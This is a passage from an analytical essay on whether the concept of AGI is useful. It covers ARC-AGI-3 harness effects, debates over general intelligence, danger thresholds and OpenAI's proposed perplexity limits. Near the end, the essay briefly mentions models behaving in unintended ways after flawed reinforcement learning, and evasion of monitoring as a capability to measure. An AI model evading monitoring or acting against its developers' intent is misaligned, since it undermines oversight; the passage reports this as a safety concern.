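Astra's best-known result, on the unfamiliar games of ARC-AGI-3, raises a similar question about a single model. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports two sets of scores because the organisation ran the model in two harnesses. A harness is the software around a model that controls what information and tools it has.

In the standard harness, Astra could carry forward only the notes it wrote. OpenAI's adapter also preserved Astra's hidden reasoning from one request to the next and compressed long conversations so the model could keep using earlier work.

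| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | OpenAI's adapter |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

Astra scored higher at its lowest setting with the adapter than at its highest setting without it. The best run with the adapter also cost less, about $19,000 compared with $26,000 without it. Many reports compare Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, but Sol used the standard harness. The fair comparison is with Astra's 62.7% on the same harness, which is still a large improvement.

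Other models benefit from a better harness too. OpenAI announced in July that changing two settings tripled its scores on the test. The Next Web reports that Claude Opus 5, which had scored 30.2%, cleared every level with a harness built by Nvidia.

There is a good case for counting the higher score. People playing these games remember what they were thinking a minute ago, and the adapter gives Astra a similar memory. OpenAI says the settings don't specifically target ARC-AGI-3, and any developer can use them. Bauschard adds that people rely on notebooks, calculators and one another, so it isn't obvious why a machine should do without its tools. Brockman told Stratechery that whether a system stores memories inside the model or in a written scratchpad is a detail, as long as it can learn and adapt.

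The case for the lower score is that every model is tested under the same conditions. ARC Prize also believes that a future AGI should be able to solve the games in the standard harness, which provides all the information needed to solve them. The 37-point gap may also reflect Astra's profile of abilities. In the standard harness, a model has to decide what will be worth remembering, and Astra was apparently much worse at this than at using what it remembered.

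The gap supports Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's point that a profile describes a model in a particular set-up. A company deciding whether to use Astra should look at the system it would run, while a researcher comparing models should keep the harness fixed. The choice of harness can also decide whether a model meets a threshold. With a cut-off of 80%, Astra would pass in one harness and fail in the other. It also matters whether the harness preserves the model's own reasoning or supplies a solution that a programmer wrote for the game. On Chollet's definition, such a solution would reflect the programmer's intelligence rather than the model's.

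In the adapter runs, Astra needed fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels. ARC Prize had tested the games on about 500 members of the public and calculated the median for each level from those who completed it. Leaving out people who gave up made this a fairly demanding standard.

Even so, ARC Prize repeated its earlier warning about such scores and is "not claiming that it is AGI". The games have fixed rules and definite goals, and real life often has neither. Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus make the same objection to benchmarks in general in *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, arguing that people mistake high scores for real-world flexibility. ARC-AGI-3 partly answers that objection because its games were new to Astra, but it can't show whether Astra would cope as well with a problem that nobody had turned into a game.

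### Newer models

Some of the unevenness has shrunk quickly. On the vision questions in Kelly and colleagues' exam, the consistency score rose from 73.9% for GPT-6 Astra to 90.2% for GPT-6.2 Astra, released about ten weeks later. Anthropic's models improved more, from 30.5% for Claude Fable 5.1 to 62.4% for Fable 5.2.

But Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra are roughly level on Epoch AI's general index, and on vision they are nearly 28 points apart.

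### A region with edges

The AI safety researcher Geoffrey Irving has compared AGI to a region whose exact borders matter only when you get close. A traveller can set out from Rome for Wales without knowing exactly where the Welsh border runs. Similarly, in 2010 it made little practical difference whether AGI meant doing most paid jobs or matching every human ability, because no machine was close to either. On this view, the dispute over Astra is what one would expect near the border, and it doesn't show that the term was always meaningless.

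A sceptic can reply that the comparison assumes a single region with disputed edges, when the definitions seem to describe different things. Language models had met Agüera y Arcas's definition by 2023, while the bet between Marcus and Brundage requires work that almost no living person could do. The definitions do overlap, since a system that could reliably do everything any person can do would satisfy most of them. But AI might have very large effects without reaching that point. Astra was the first model that OpenAI placed in its "critical" category for cybersecurity, and the company slowed the release to do more safety testing. It made that decision because of one ability, without having to settle whether Astra was an AGI.

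## Whether to give up the concept of AGI

If OpenAI could decide how to release Astra without settling whether it was an AGI, perhaps nobody needs the concept. Some people who would drop the concept deny that general intelligence exists. Others think AGI is a bad goal for research, or that it would be more useful to measure something more specific.

### Does general intelligence exist?

Alison Gopnik calls AGI "a very good marketing slogan". She denies that general intelligence exists in people or machines, drawing on the idea that abilities compete with each other. In her example, reported in Scientific American, young children learn fast and flexibly because their minds are changing so quickly, but they are poor long-term planners for the same reason. She expects similar limits in machines.

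Even if abilities compete for resources within a mind, some minds can be better all round than others. Suppose small AI systems have 100 units of computing to divide between learning and planning, large ones have 200, and each unit adds one point of ability. The small systems score 50 and 50, 70 and 30, or 30 and 70. The large ones score 100 and 100, 120 and 80, or 80 and 120. Among systems of the same size, every extra point of learning means one less point of planning. But across all six systems the two abilities correlate at 0.40, and every large system's weaker ability is higher than every small system's stronger one.

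Gopnik's argument is a good reason to report a profile, which would show how a system had divided its resources. It counts against a threshold only if no system could reach the required level in every ability at once. Most adults can both learn and plan, so the highest level a system could reach in all abilities together can't be far below the ordinary human level.

In December 2025 Yann LeCun, an AI researcher who was then leaving Meta, argued that human intelligence is itself specialised. He said people are bad at chess because they don't have enough memory to search through many possible sequences of moves. Fast Company's *Is the quest for artificial general intelligence misguided* (2025) quotes him as saying that we feel general because we can only think of problems we can grasp, and that there are many others we can't imagine.

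Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, replied that LeCun was "just plain incorrect" and had confused general intelligence with universal intelligence. The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"* reports that Hassabis accepted that any finite system has to specialise somewhat. But he described brains and large AI models as approximate Turing machines, idealised computers that can carry out any computation given enough time and memory. He argued that such a system could, in theory, learn anything computable. He also found it amazing that brains evolved for hunting and gathering had invented chess.

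The point about Turing machines proves little, because an ordinary office computer is an approximate Turing machine too. 4gravitons (2025) makes this observation in *AGI Is an Economic Term, Not a Computer Science Term*, and adds that AI researchers are after heuristics rather than this kind of generality. Heuristics are the fast but unreliable methods people use when they have no exact procedure. The invention of chess is better evidence, because it shows that people can do a great deal that evolution never prepared them for, even if it is a tiny part of everything a mind could do.

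LeCun later said he objected to using "general" to mean "human level", according to Crypto India Magazine's *Demis Hassabis and Yann LeCun Clash*. That is mostly an objection to the name. If OpenAI's charter had defined "human-level AI" instead, with the same condition about economically valuable work, the same systems would meet the definition. But LeCun's argument does count against treating a list of human abilities as a complete account of intelligence.

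### What the no-free-lunch theorem supports

Hassabis's concession about specialisation refers to the no-free-lunch theorem, which Chollet also used against the idea of absolute generality. In a small example of the theorem, a program sees the first two digits of a three-digit sequence of 0s and 1s and has to guess the third. Of the eight possible sequences, a program that always repeats the second digit is right for four (000, 011, 100 and 111), and one that always switches is right for the other four. Every other fixed rule also gets four out of eight, because each opening pair has one sequence that ends in 0 and one that ends in 1.

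The programs tie only if all eight sequences are equally common. If 000 and 111 each turn up 35% of the time, and the other six 5% each, the repeating program is right 80% of the time and the switching program 20%.

The theorem therefore supports LeCun's claim that nobody is general across all possible problems. It doesn't count against a threshold defined by specific tasks, such as paid jobs, because those are a small and highly patterned selection of possible problems. It doesn't favour profiles either. No method is best at every conceivable planning problem, so anyone who used the theorem to reject the concept of general intelligence would also have to reject the concept of planning ability.

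A system that does better than average on some problems must do worse on others. This gives little support to Gopnik's claim about trade-offs, because all the system's losses could come on patternless problems that nobody will ever need to solve.

### Phlogiston and word processors

Shannon Vallor, a philosopher of technology at the University of Edinburgh, compares general intelligence to phlogiston, a substance that chemists once thought burning materials gave off. In a post that 4gravitons quotes, she argues that a richer scientific account can explain anything the concept was used to explain. In the abstract of a talk at the Santa Fe Institute, she urges scientists to help "delegitimise" the concept in research and policy. She would ask which intelligent capabilities people and the planet need but lack, rather than when AGI will arrive.

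The comparison with phlogiston works best against *g* as a cause. Chemists proposed phlogiston to explain burning, and some psychologists propose a single general ability to explain why people who do well on one test tend to do well on others. If a rival explanation turns out to be right, psychologists may abandon that single ability as chemists abandoned phlogiston. But a threshold for AGI based on paid work describes a result and doesn't depend on *g*. A profile of abilities doesn't depend on it either, as long as nobody assumes that each ability corresponds to a distinct mechanism inside the machine.

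4gravitons sympathises with Vallor but thinks AGI makes sense as a product, like a word processor. "Word processor" isn't a scientific category, since processing words takes many different capabilities and typewriters already had some of them. People still know what the term means, and word processors transformed office work without doing everything a secretary did in the 1960s. Similarly, an AGI would be a machine that can do enough intellectual tasks for employers to use it instead of hiring people.

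This argument is a good reason to keep the term "AGI", but it does little to support a sharp threshold. Nobody needed to know exactly when a program first counted as a word processor, and no contract depended on the date.

*Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* keeps the concept of general intelligence but drops the assumption that it must look human. On this account, odd mistakes alone don't show that a system lacks outstanding general intelligence, and an excellent IQ test score doesn't show that it has broad abilities. That seems right, but it means that judging whether a system has general intelligence would require testing it on a wide range of tasks, which is most of the work of profiling its abilities.

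### AGI as a research goal

Blili-Hamelin and colleagues don't need to show that general intelligence is unreal. They argue that making AGI the "north-star goal" of AI research worsens six existing problems, which they call traps. They don't separate thresholds from profiles, but the traps affect the two differently:

| Trap | What goes wrong | Which view it counts against |
|---|---|---|
| Illusion of consensus | People with different goals think they share one | Mainly thresholds that nobody has spelled out |
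| Supercharging bad science | Vague claims are hard to test | Both |
| Presuming value-neutrality | Researchers present value judgements as technical choices | Both |
| Goal lottery | Money or luck determines the goal | Mainly thresholds |
| Generality debt | Calling a tool general postpones decisions about its purpose | Mainly thresholds |
| Normalized exclusion | Affected people and other disciplines have no say | Either, depending on who writes the definition |

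As an example of bad science, they cite researchers who called a model's ability to link objects with their visual surroundings "imagination". A profile can contain the same mistake, because column headings such as "reasoning" and "social cognition" are also borrowed from psychology. They also complain that researchers often explore data and then present their findings as if they had set out to test them. Researchers can avoid this without giving up on general ability, as Zhu did by setting standards in advance.

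According to the argument about values, calling a system intelligent implies a view about which abilities are worth having, just as calling a person healthy implies a view about which bodily conditions are good. *Unsocial Intelligence* (2024), an earlier paper by Blili-Hamelin and others, calls intelligence a "thick" concept, the philosophers' term for one that both describes and evaluates, as "courageous" does. A threshold based on paid work doesn't count raising one's own children. A profile also involves value judgments, since Hendrycks and colleagues chose to give speed as many points as reasoning and to leave out movement.

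Blili-Hamelin and colleagues go too far when they criticise Warne and Burningham for defining intelligence statistically. Choosing the tests involves values, but whether people's scores on them correlate is a matter of fact.

The name "goal lottery" comes from an earlier argument that deep learning, the method behind today's language models, succeeded partly because suitable computer chips happened to be available. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues think incentives explain the popularity of economic definitions of AGI better than scientific merit does. They are wary even of Chollet's ARC puzzles, because media attention encourages companies to compete for the top score. A threshold is more likely to encourage this competition, since being first to AGI is a single enormous prize, but publishing a profile could still create ten smaller contests.

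"Generality debt" is a play on technical debt, the work programmers put off when they take a shortcut. Engineers normally test a product under the conditions in which people will use it, but a system that is supposed to work anywhere has no such conditions. Writing a profile does part of the postponed work because somebody has to specify the abilities, but a hospital that buys the system still has to decide what to use it for. The no-free-lunch theorem offers some support for this trap alone, since no system is good at everything and somebody has to choose which tasks matter. It has no bearing on the other five, which concern how people use a word, because it is a theorem about algorithms.

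Blili-Hamelin and colleagues consider whether researchers should define AGI better instead of abandoning it. They credit Morris and colleagues with reducing the illusion of consensus, and accept that they can't rule out an account of AGI that avoids the traps. They would still drop AGI as a goal, for two main reasons. They want the field to pursue many specific goals, whereas people usually adopt AGI as a goal because they want one unifying vision. They also think the words "general" and "intelligence" will attract hype however carefully someone defines them.

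These are good reasons not to organise a field around AGI, but weaker reasons to stop using the concept. Economists talk about recessions without aiming for one, and a forecaster can use a definition of AGI without hoping that anybody builds it. If the field must have a single goal, Blili-Hamelin and colleagues would choose supporting and benefiting human beings. People disagree about what benefits them at least as much as they disagree about AGI, so this goal could also produce an illusion of consensus. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues suggest that the public could work out what the goal means through democratic debate, but the public could debate the meaning of AGI in the same way.

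### Limits on specific abilities

People worried about catastrophic risk have another reason to move beyond the concept of AGI. Kaj Sotala, who writes about AI risk, argues that the term was useful when nearly all AI was narrow and a few researchers wanted to distinguish their work from it. Language models have since become general in an unexpected way. Developers can train them for an immense range of tasks, but the models are much worse at learning new things while in use.

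Sotala's main point is that an AI system could become very powerful in some areas while staying far below human level in others, and could be dangerous without ever being an AGI. Someone who thinks AGI is decades away might wrongly conclude there is little to fear until then. Sotala would ask which abilities AI systems will have, what tasks those abilities will allow, and what the systems could do as a result.

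One can do that and still use the term AGI, so this isn't a decisive reason to drop it. But Sotala is right that a date for AGI is a poor guide to when the danger starts. Hendrycks and colleagues, who defend a definition of AGI, allow for this by listing other kinds of AI separately. Cyberwarfare AI could carry out sophisticated attacks on critical infrastructure, and recursive AI could do all AI research and development without people. Either might come before or after AGI.

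Some AI companies already set limits in this way. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, explains that developers specify in advance which capabilities would pose an intolerable risk without enough safeguards. One such capability is helping people with only basic technical training to make and use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. To test for it, researchers can ask novices to work through a simulation of the main steps, some with the model and some without. If 10% succeed without the model and 25% succeed with it, the model has raised the success rate by 15 percentage points. The size of that increase matters for safety, and the model's percentile on a biology exam may not predict it well.

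These danger limits are thresholds too, but a system is over the limit if *any* listed ability reaches its cut-off, whereas a minimum rule for AGI requires *every* ability to do so. If every cut-off is 90, a system that scores 95 for cyberattacks, 20 for memory and 60 for vision is far from being an AGI but is already over the limit for cyberattacks.

A list of dangerous abilities can leave one out, or miss a danger that comes from combining abilities that look harmless separately. In these cases a general score may give a useful early warning, because AI abilities have strongly tended to rise together.

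The tests are also becoming less useful. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* explains that companies justify releasing a model partly by showing that the risk it poses is below some level. A low test score can help rule out a dangerous ability, but developers lose that evidence once models pass nearly every test. The post suggests testing models on unsolved problems, such as those in mathematics. That would keep the tests hard, but a model that can't answer open questions in mathematics might still be able to help somebody make a weapon.

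The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in the US Congress in September 2026, would outlaw a general category, superintelligent AI, as well as systems with any of a list of "precursor" traits. Like the company limits, the list would let regulators act on one trait before anyone had judged a system's overall intelligence. But the bill would prohibit the system itself, whereas under the company limits a company can release a model with a dangerous ability if its safeguards are good enough.

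The wording of each trait therefore matters a great deal, because a broadly worded one could easily outlaw existing AI. Reason magazine objected in a November 2026 headline that the bill "would criminalize today's AI". Casar has since called for Congress to prioritize a narrower ban on AI that builds better AI, which is close to what Hendrycks and colleagues call recursive AI.

### Perplexity as a single measure

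OpenAI's leaders have instead proposed a general measure that needs no list of abilities. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Jakub Pachocki (2026) argued that AI companies should use perplexity to compare their models and "inform shared safety standards". Eight days later, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman asked AI companies to agree on limits to AI's intelligence, with safeguards in place before each increase (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*).

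Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text that it didn't see in training. Language models process text as tokens, which are words or parts of words. At each point, the model gives a probability to every possible next token. If p₁, p₂, …, pₙ are the probabilities it gave to the tokens that really came next, then

loss = −(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln pₙ) / n, and perplexity = e^loss.

Suppose a model gives the four correct tokens in a short text probabilities of 0.5, 0.25, 0.5 and 0.25. Its loss is 1.04 and its perplexity is 2.8, so it is about as uncertain as if it were choosing among 2.8 equally likely tokens. Lower values are better, and a perfect predictor would have a loss of 0 and a perplexity of 1.

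*OpenAI will KI-Tempo an der Perplexity messen* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that OpenAI measures its models on its internal source code. *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (overfeed.news, 2026) lists losses of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, 0.91 for GPT-4, and 0.76 for a model that began to produce groundbreaking mathematics. OpenAI expects further "transformative capabilities" at about 0.68 to 0.70.

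Pachocki defends the measure by arguing that most AI methods harness an intelligence that comes from one simple process, learning to predict or compress a huge amount of data. Predicting a physics textbook requires some knowledge of physics, and predicting a detective story requires some grasp of people's motives, so one number could reflect many abilities. The measure may also be a better basis for a limit than the amount of computing used in training, because developers keep finding ways to train more capable models with less computing. 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026) reports that most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026, including some that advanced the state of the art, took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train. A limit set at 10²⁶ operations would not have covered those models.

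Jared Kaplan replied for Anthropic in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He called loss "an excellent research tool" but gave three objections to basing a limit on it. The first is that loss does not account for reinforcement learning, the later stage of training in which developers reward a model for things like solving problems and writing code. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 have almost the same loss, but 凤凰网 reports that they score 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's internal measure of general capability. GPT-4.5 has a lower loss than o3 but also a lower capability score (137 against 149), so a limit on loss alone could have stopped GPT-4.5 and allowed the more capable o3.

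OpenAI's own perplexity figures support this objection. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, thezvi (2026) points out that they show little difference between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came out almost three years later. In that period, GPT-5 more than doubled GPT-4's total on the scorecard by Hendrycks and colleagues, so perplexity would not have shown most of that progress.

Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, estimates how much models would still improve under a limit on perplexity. Among reasoning models with downloadable weights, scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index at a fixed perplexity rose 52% as fast as the best scores for such models, with a plausible range of 35% to 75%. If the best models would otherwise gain 10 points a year, models held at one perplexity would still gain about five. Under a real limit, developers would probably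 put more effort into the later stages of training, so progress might slow by less than half. The estimate may not apply to the leading companies' models.

Kaplan's second objection is that the measure is easy to game. A developer could change its training to make the loss look worse without making the model less capable. Changes made for other reasons can also affect the loss. Suppose the logarithms for a passage add up to −100. A model that divides the passage into 100 tokens has a loss of 1.0, while one that divides it into 125 has a loss of 0.8, although both predict the passage equally well. Dividing by the number of characters instead would fix this problem. But *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) notes that Anthropic and OpenAI also use different test data, so only the shapes of their curves can be compared.

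The third objection is that a limit on loss would push companies towards more reinforcement learning, which Kaplan thinks is more likely to make models behave in ways their developers didn't intend. According to 凤凰网, Anthropic has evidence that flawed reinforcement learning tasks contributed to some recent incidents. This may be the most serious objection, because the limit could make the models that stay within it more dangerous.

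Kaplan's objections are convincing against a limit on loss alone, but OpenAI didn't propose one. By Kaplan's account, Pachocki suggested limits based on "loss and other measurements", which companies would not cross until they were better at understanding and monitoring AI behaviour. OpenAI also acknowledges in its post that a model's step-by-step reasoning doesn't lower its perplexity. The two companies mainly disagree about how much weight to give loss and what else to measure. Kaplan would add a model's overall capability after all its training, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much it speeds up AI research. That amounts to a short profile, with two entries chosen because of the danger they pose.

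Another weakness of a limit on loss is that nobody knows in advance what a model will be able to do at a given loss. The AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, whom thezvi quotes, remarked that no one had predicted which capabilities would appear at which loss. Companies could agree to stop at a loss of 0.70 and find that a dangerous ability had already appeared at 0.73, so they would still need to test for that ability directly.
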